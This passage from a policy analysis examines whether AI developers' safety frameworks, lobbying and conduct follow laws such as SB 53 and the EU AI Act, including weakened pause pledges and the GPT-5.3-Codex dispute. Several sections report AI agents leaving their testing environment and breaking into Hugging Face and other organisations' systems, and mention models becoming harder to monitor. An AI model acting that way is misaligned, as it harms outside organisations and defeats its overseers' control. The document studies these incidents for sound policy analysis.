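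### Rules for companion chatbots and sexual images

Lawsuits over chatbots also prompted California's politicians to pass new bills, according to the Los Angeles Times. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

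SB 243 excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service or internal work. The law can therefore apply to one product and not to another built on the same model, and a developer can comply by changing the app without retraining the model.

Sexual images brought faster changes, though some applied only in certain places. In January 2026 users of X prompted Grok to undress people in photographs. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block requests to generate such images where they are illegal. By then Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened its formal investigation after the announcement. X had reacted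 within days to several authorities and much bad publicity. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about the cost of keeping two versions would predict that part of its response depended on local law, since a filter is cheap to vary by country.

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the date approached. Unlike a lawsuit, the rules gave the companies a fixed deadline and applied to both at once. They also cover how people relate to a chatbot, while China's existing filing system mostly examines what the chatbot says.

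In all these cases the companies changed features that users can see, such as age checks, characters and image tools. The changes protect people who use a product, or people whose photographs others upload to it. None of them required a developer to find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Where consumer pressure touches catastrophic risk

The October complaints against OpenAI go further and raise the danger of agents that commit computer crimes or act against their user's wishes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The complaints from Oregon and Texas also connect ChatGPT to shootings, which are far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk but much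 closer to it than a wrong answer about taxes. No court has ruled on these claims.

A family can sue a developer over a death, but liability works poorly for the largest harms. Nobody can sue over an engineered pandemic before it happens, and the damages afterward would exceed everything the developer owned, so it would pay for only a fraction of the harm. A company that bases its precautions on what courts might take from it will spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes. Consumer protection law partly avoids this, since a state can sue over a false safety claim before the danger has caused a disaster, but a company can reduce its exposure to such suits by claiming less.

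The companies' records also suggest that consumer exposure does not lead to careful work on severe risk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all run public chatbots, and the FTC included all four or their parent companies in its inquiry. Yet OpenAI ranks second of nine in the AI Safety Index and xAI seventh. Anthropic, whose customers include many businesses, scores highest, but the index covers testing for weapons and loss-of-control risks, which business buyers rarely ask about.

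Texas has made the most ambitious demand, asking the court to bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's safety and agreed to the release. That would come close to the approval system Tegmark wants, though only for one company in one state. The review would still come too late for some dangers because it applies only to public release. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during the company's own testing.

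## Do firms act before the law arrives, and retreat when it recedes?

Frontier safety frameworks are useful for checking whether developers add safety measures while a law looks likely and drop them once it doesn't, because companies date and number each version. Most of the leading American developers published a framework between September 2023 and February 2025. By July 2026, four of them had weakened their most demanding promise, to stop developing or releasing a model until its safeguards were good enough.

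### When the frameworks appeared

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The commitments carried no penalties. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and for several it was the first such promise. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk would become intolerable. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

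| Date | What developers published | Political events nearby | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic: first Responsible Scaling Policy | EU negotiating the AI Act | Before SB 1047 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: first Preparedness Framework | EU negotiators had just agreed on the AI Act | Before SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind: first Frontier Safety Framework | SB 1047 before California's legislature; Seoul summit days later | After a bill |
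| October 2024 | Anthropic: version 2.0 | Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier | After a failed bill |
| February 2025 | Meta, Amazon and Microsoft: first frameworks; xAI: a draft | Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul | After a public pledge |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: version 2 | SB 53 before California's legislature | After a bill |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: version 3 | EU Code published in July; SB 53 awaiting signature | After a law in the EU and a bill in California |
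| December 2025 | Anthropic and xAI: frameworks for SB 53 | SB 53 due to take effect on 1 January | After a law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: version 3.0 | SB 53 in force | After a law |
| April to June 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI: new or revised frameworks | EU fines possible from 2 August | After a law |

The EU was already negotiating the AI Act in 2023, so no company in the table acted before any bill existed. Anthropic and OpenAI did act before SB 1047, which reached California's legislature in February 2024, and neither had a deadline to meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind's framework came out five months after that. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both. If that is right, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were partly following a rival, either because they thought it was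 a good idea or because they didn't want to look careless beside Anthropic.

The February 2025 group is the clearest case of companies meeting a deadline. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had publicly promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by a set date, and nine months later all four published within a few weeks of the Paris summit. The promise evidently prompted them to publish, even without a penalty, but Mistral and Zhipu AI signed it too and had published no framework by June 2026.

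From late 2025, developers published safety documents shortly before legal deadlines. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and published its explanation 13 days before the law took effect. xAI dated its own one day before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute also observed that five American developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

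### Why the dates do not show motive

So much happened in AI policy in these years that almost any publication date falls near something. Take twelve events:

- in 2023, the British AI safety summit (November) and the EU's agreement on the AI Act (December);
- in 2024, the introduction of SB 1047 (February), the Seoul summit (May), the AI Act's entry into force (August) and the SB 1047 veto (September);
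- in 2025, the Paris summit (February), the Code of Practice (July), the signing of SB 53 (September) and Governor Hochul's first approval of the RAISE Act (December);
- in 2026, the start of SB 53 (January) and the signing of the amended RAISE Act (March).

Of the 34 months from September 2023 to June 2026, 27 contain one of these events or are next to a month that does, so a company that chose its publication date at random would have appeared to respond to politics about four times in five.

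Publication dates also lag decisions. Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new version gave Anthropic more room to relax its safeguards if rivals were careless, but few companies could draft, review and approve such a policy in 16 days, so the timing is weak evidence of a retreat. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted more flexibility after a year of working under the first version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

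Models also became more capable during the same period. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. A company that cared only about the danger would also have rewritten its framework as its models improved. Growing capability can prompt both legislators to write laws and companies to write frameworks, which can make one look like the cause of the other.

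### What the companies lobbied for

Companies can publish the same framework whether they want a law or hope to prevent one, but their lobbying will differ. The Future of Life Institute collected the positions of American developers up to late 2025.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal pre-emption of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | None listed | Opposed it |
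| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public stance | None listed | Supported it |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed it | A trade group representing Google opposed it | A trade group with ties to Google opposed it | Asked for federal leadership and warned against state rules |
| Meta | Opposed it | No public stance | Opposed it through affiliated groups | Supported it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

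OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all wrote safety frameworks and opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill that would have gone furthest beyond them. The pre-emption model predicts this combination, since a company that has paid for voluntary measures wants to avoid also paying to comply with a law. OpenAI argued that the bill's requirements for outside evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation. It later wrote to Governor Newsom, urging California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules rather than add its own. But a company could sincerely want safe models and still think SB 1047 a bad law, so the opposition shows only that these companies preferred their own rules to California's.

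Anthropic describes its policy as preparation for regulation. It says it hoped in 2023 that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform AI laws. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he hoped regulators would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if they had the political will to act. Otherwise, the practices "might be the best we could get".

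Anthropic's lobbying partly fits this account. It endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI and Meta took no public position, and it opposed federal efforts, backed by the Trump administration, to override state AI laws. However, SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, as the company repeated in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), so most of the new burden fell on rivals that had done less. SB 1047 would have burdened Anthropic more, and the company was much less eager to support it.

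### How the pledges to pause changed

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates worried about catastrophic risk, so their disapproval is unsurprising. But readers can compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's old and new wording for themselves.

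Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The policy had an escape clause from the beginning, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI review by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

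Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and replaced the pledge. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay a model in two situations, and only for a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

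- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from such a model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, because it is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. People worry most about this kind of close race with at least one careless company.

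Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it said it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, it also said it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. That commits it to very little, although critics could quote the sentence if Anthropic never seemed to consider pausing.

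OpenAI made its promises conditional earlier, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before release for a system with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

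The clause has more conditions than Anthropic's new policy, but the last condition is easy to meet when the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gives the company's leaders the final decision, so they can reject the internal safety group's advice. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI no longer treated unidentified dangers as a category to prepare for, and instead planned to revise the framework once such dangers became known.

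The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions and that Meta had also backslid.

### Whether the threat of law faded

Federal politics turned against regulation between firms' first pledges and their last retreats. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Republicans in Congress then tried to pass a ten-year block on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop that proposal in July 2025, but Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

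Anthropic names an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons for rewriting its policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says its main purpose was to correct design flaws, and denies that the company had only just realised that sufficient regulation was unlikely. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, since early 2025, when the new administration took office and he joined Anthropic full time. The timing therefore fits either explanation.

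The loosening also began too early for federal politics to explain all of it. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, a month before the presidential election.

The threat of law persisted in some places. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws, and the EU gained the power to impose fines. But a law that could stop a release, as SB 1047 would have done, became less likely. The laws that passed mainly require publication and reporting.

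Companies' frameworks have changed in the same direction as the laws. They now contain more of what the law requires, such as listed risks and procedures, and fewer firm promises to pause. This is what one would expect if legal pressure drives companies. But a company that ignored the law and considered only costs would have made the same changes, because publishing is much cheaper than pausing.

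A company might drop a promise to pause when a law becomes less likely for one of two reasons. It may have made the promise only to keep legislators away, in which case it would be glad that the law had failed. Or it may have been willing to pause as long as a law made its rivals pause too, in which case it would keep asking for one. Anthropic has behaved more like the second kind of company, since it went on calling for a federal law after both Trump's election and its own retreat. OpenAI, Google and Meta spent 2025 asking for less state regulation, which fits the first kind better.

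In February 2026, Anthropic also added some measures that no law in force required. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and arranges outside reviews of these reports in certain cases. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Companies already have to give authorities similar information under SB 53 and the EU Code, as Williams and Freund note, but they don't have to publish it in this form. A company that did only what current or expected law required would have had no reason to add these measures.

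### Rivals and the rising cost of a pause

The first reason Anthropic gives in version 3.0 is competition. It argues that a company that pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's clause also concerns rivals. The institute's reviewers found a version of the same exception at all the developers and warned that it rewards a race to the bottom.

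Karnofsky is more pessimistic about the race than Tegmark, who thinks each developer would gladly wait if the others had to. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would rather race whatever the others did. An agreement among willing companies would therefore not restrain them, but a law that covered them could.

But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge. The pledge barely constrained it then because its models were nowhere near the thresholds, but by 2026 they were much closer. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, the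 ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

The old threshold did not in itself require a pause, although the timing looks bad. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a case for how it had reduced the risk that the model pursued harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on that kind of risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. The next thresholds were more demanding, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Crossing those would probably have required Anthropic to protect a model's weights against theft by states. The research organisation RAND says its highest security level, aimed at the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

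Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If declaring that a model had crossed a line could halt the company's work, everyone had a reason to find that it hadn't. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this sort, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The tests were too uncertain to settle whether a model had crossed a line. Anthropic adopted its stricter weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high.

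This is a real problem, but any promise to pause will have it. The promise is only useful if it binds when the company would rather go on. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now regard all such commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a more forgiving view. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also observe that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

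They worry, though, that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. If Anthropic helped to spread the frameworks, as it claims, it could help to spread the retreat too. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months earlier, however, so Anthropic didn't start all of the retreat.

### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

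Penalties for breaking a published framework may lead lawyers to prefer weaker promises, which could explain why the pledges to pause weakened when publication became compulsory. Anthropic's two documents are a good test of this because it wrote one in response to the law and the other voluntarily.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy separate. It said the policy would set out what it believed best practice should be, even where that exceeded or differed from legal requirements. Anthropic gave another reason in version 3.0 of the policy, which uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines the phrase by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage. Keeping the policy short and moving every legal obligation elsewhere is sensible because the two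 documents have different purposes.

The separation also has a legal advantage that Anthropic doesn't mention, because a promise to delay a model is probably harder to enforce under SB 53 if it appears only in the voluntary policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy just over nine weeks after it published the compliance framework.

The legal documents do not simply promise less than the voluntary ones, though we would expect them to if fear of enforcement had weakened the promises. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 3.0 of its voluntary policy no longer mentions, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 goes further, saying that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. That passage has no exception for what rivals do,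 but OpenAI's voluntary framework does.

OpenAI has left itself room in another way, by deciding for itself what is acceptable and treating whether a model has reached a danger threshold as a "holistic judgment". It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. An attorney general could sue over this promise but would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken it.

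The timing also counts against this explanation. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024 and OpenAI added its own in April 2025, both before SB 53 passed. The fine alone is also a poor reason to delete the pledge, because a pause of a few weeks would cost a leading developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would do more damage than the fine, however.

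The law may have had more influence on the form of Anthropic's new promises. Many are now goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", an approach it says it borrowed from the transparency laws it had supported. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensured that companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly later", as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it abandoned the pledge to pause, with a long public explanation. SB 53 would have allowed that even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publicly justify the change.

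### Conditional calls for a pause

By July 2026, several companies that had weakened their own pledges were again talking about pausing. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. OpenAI also called for global institutions that could slow development when needed.

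All of these offers required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Competition explains these calls best, since their conditions are almost entirely about rivals. The calls also fit a company that would accept a pause if the law imposed it on everyone. Fear of enforcement explains them badly, because a company worried about being held to its written promises would have little reason to raise the subject of pausing again. A company glad to see the threat of regulation fade would also have no obvious reason to call for a pause, unless it expected the threat to return.

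A company also risks little by offering to stop if every serious competitor in the United States and China stops too, because it does not expect to have to. Karnofsky expected a similar reaction to Anthropic's rewrite. He wrote that regulators might conclude that the companies' talk of ambitious safety measures meant little, or that companies could not keep risks low without regulation, and he thought both conclusions mostly true.

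Their lobbying is better evidence of their commitment to safety. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should press harder for strong regulation. The institute's reviewers similarly asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public policy positions into line with their safety commitments. OpenAI could do that by dropping its support for federal pre-emption of state AI laws, without waiting for the United States or China to agree to anything.

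## Does conduct follow the published documents?

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under it. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August, but so far it has only sent them questions. So no court has decided whether a developer kept its written promises. The available evidence is one disputed complaint, the Commission's inquiries, and what companies did after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

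### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

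OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked that ability.

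The two sides disagreed about the framework's wording and about the model. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should still have clarified the rule before the release.

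OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. For this model, it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

To win a case, California's attorney general would have to show either that the sentence had only one reasonable meaning or that the model had an ability nobody can measure well. This makes vague promises hard to enforce under SB 53, and OpenAI made this one in a document it wrote before the law existed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

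The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no outcome seems to have become public since. The office may have found no breach, or it may still be looking. It also had other priorities. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* ("California sets up a department to oversee artificial intelligence"), relaying a Reuters interview from February, describes a programme to build the office's AI expertise. Attorney General Rob Bonta singled out chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors or tell them how to kill themselves. He was also still pursuing xAI over Grok's sexualised images, even after the company had added blocks.

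Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that month that it was too soon to judge the law. He predicted that the audits dropped from his bill could return under California's next governor. An auditor would have helped in the Codex dispute, because someone outside OpenAI would have had to decide what the framework required.

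The law may still have had a small effect. OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed sentence in the safety report before anyone had complained, and it had more reason to do so once breaking its framework could cost it money. But OpenAI released the model without the extra safeguards, so any effect outsiders can see is limited to that one paragraph of explanation.

### Break-ins that the reporting rules missed

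OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed frameworks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

California's emergency office receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53, but the law did not require one for the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. About 700 agents joined the attack on another company's servers, but nobody was hurt.

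Whether European law covered the attack is disputed. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing that takes place before a product reaches the market. But the exemption fits some of the facts badly. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, named GPT-5.6 Sol in a headline as one of the models that escaped, alongside unreleased ones, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on sale that same month.

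OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents anyway, before they became public, according to officials cited in a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. This counts in favour of the companies, and also of the Act. Its enforcement powers were due to begin within days, on 2 August, which gave both companies good reason to report early.

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days later. A duty to report an incident within 15 days of discovering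 it has little effect if the developer has not noticed what its agents are doing.

### The Commission's first requests

Until August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had led to no agreement. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

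The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices") reported them on 26 August.

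One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks. The second set makes the training summary the European duty with the most visible enforcement so far.

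It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, but notes that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says all the companies that received the safety questions replied.

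In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report without having verified it, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

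On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that month that formal investigations could still follow, so the October headlines probably used the word "investigating" loosely. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again over AI incidents"), she says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view. She adds that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

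The Commission's new questions cover how many incidents occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and how the companies corrected their practices afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* ("Brussels wants more explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic"). Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is also asking about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

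These questions are about conduct, which California has not publicly asked about. But the answers go to the AI Office, which has published none of them. If the August requests led a company to improve its security, outsiders could not yet know.

### Fuller frameworks with gaps in the same places

The companies' documents are easier to check. The five American developers had published fuller frameworks as their legal deadlines neared. In July, however, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded none of the frameworks above a B- and gave xAI's a D. The reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release.

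Each of these gaps makes it harder to catch a company breaking its promises. For example, a company might promise to hold back any model that gives "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. The company would then decide what counts as significant, usually after seeing the result. If it had instead promised to hold back any model that raises beginners' success on a fixed set of laboratory tasks from 10 to 25 percent, another laboratory could run the test and determine whether the model had reached that threshold.

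In Cumming's announcement of the December 2025 index, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, asks companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. He says that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten or higher. Nobody can currently calculate the overall risk with any confidence, so thresholds for single tests are more realistic.

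The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, whose judgement OpenAI cited in the Codex dispute. Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to say in their frameworks who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

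Signing the Code did not settle the matter, partly because the requirement itself is unclear. On 28 October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of this commitment. It concentrates on how providers should divide the four responsibilities, because that is where clarification is most needed, and offers a checklist. A company that had given a vague answer by July could therefore say that it had not been told what a good answer required.

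Studies that compare frameworks with the Code are of limited use here because they examine only texts. Stelling and colleagues' mapping of company policies to the Code can show that a company has promised something similar, but not whether the company has done it.

Companies publish little about whether they keep promises that nobody checks. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect the weights of unreleased models. Wang and colleagues examined 16 signatories in a 2025 study and found that 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 on how they protected model weights. These companies may still have guarded their weights carefully, and they have some reason not to describe their defences to thieves.

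The Foundation Model Transparency Index later found that eight of 13 companies disclosed something about model weight security, compared with five of 16 in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies covered different companies and used different standards, so the comparison only suggests a rise. The rise came partly because the index's researchers sent companies a questionnaire, and they finished scoring before SB 53 took effect. Although the questionnaire carried no penalty, companies responded by publishing information that they had not published after their promise to the White House. These disclosures did not necessarily make the weights more secure.

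### Why some developers paused

After the break-ins, OpenAI announced a pause in part of its training in August and a wider one in September, and Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training. A company gives up far more by pausing training than by adding a paragraph to a framework, so these pauses are better evidence of what influences companies' behavior.

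| Date in 2026 | Event | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Publicity |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Publicity |
| 24 July | Press reports that AI executives want more detail from OpenAI | Publicity, from peers |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its own incidents | Publicity |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | Law |
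| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI | Law |
| 10 August | California holds a hearing on the attack | Law and publicity |
| Mid-August | OpenAI announces its first pause | |
| 24 August | The Commission sends its first requests | Law |
| End of August | Anthropic reports its pause | |
| September | OpenAI announces a wider pause | |

No law in force required a developer to stop training after incidents like these. SB 53 did not even require a report, and the Commission sent its first requests after OpenAI's first pause. Legal pressure could still have contributed, because the attorneys general had written to OpenAI two weeks earlier. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The coalition believed that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws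 (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). States had already sued OpenAI over other matters, so it had to take the letter seriously.

Publicity had more time to influence disclosure. Three days after OpenAI's admission, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported pressure from within the industry. By the end of July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) had contrasted the victim's full account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI and outside investigators later published far more. Publicity probably prompted much of that disclosure, since no statute required a public account.

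The pauses are harder to explain by publicity alone. An agent that breaks out of a test exposes a fault in the developer's security, which the developer has to fix to protect its code, its customers and the rest of its research. According to KQED, OpenAI admitted that it needed better protection during evaluations and better "monitoring during internal testing". A company might pause for those reasons whether or not it cared about the public.

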